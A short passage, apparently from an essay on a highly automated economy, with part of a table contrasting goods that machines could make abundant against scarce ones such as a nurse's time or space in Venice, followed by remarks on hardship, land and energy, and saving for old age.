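| Health | Diagnosis and common drugs | A human nurse's time |
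| Education | Lessons | A place at a university that turns most people away |
| Entertainment | Films and games | A seat at the cup final |
| Travel | The journey | Space in Venice |

The middle column includes most of what poor households struggle to pay for, so an economy that provided those things to everyone would remove much hardship. Food and energy are the least certain entries, because machines might compete with people for land and power. People could also gradually stop saving for old age or illness, but only if they had good reason to trust that their income, or the free goods, would keep coming.
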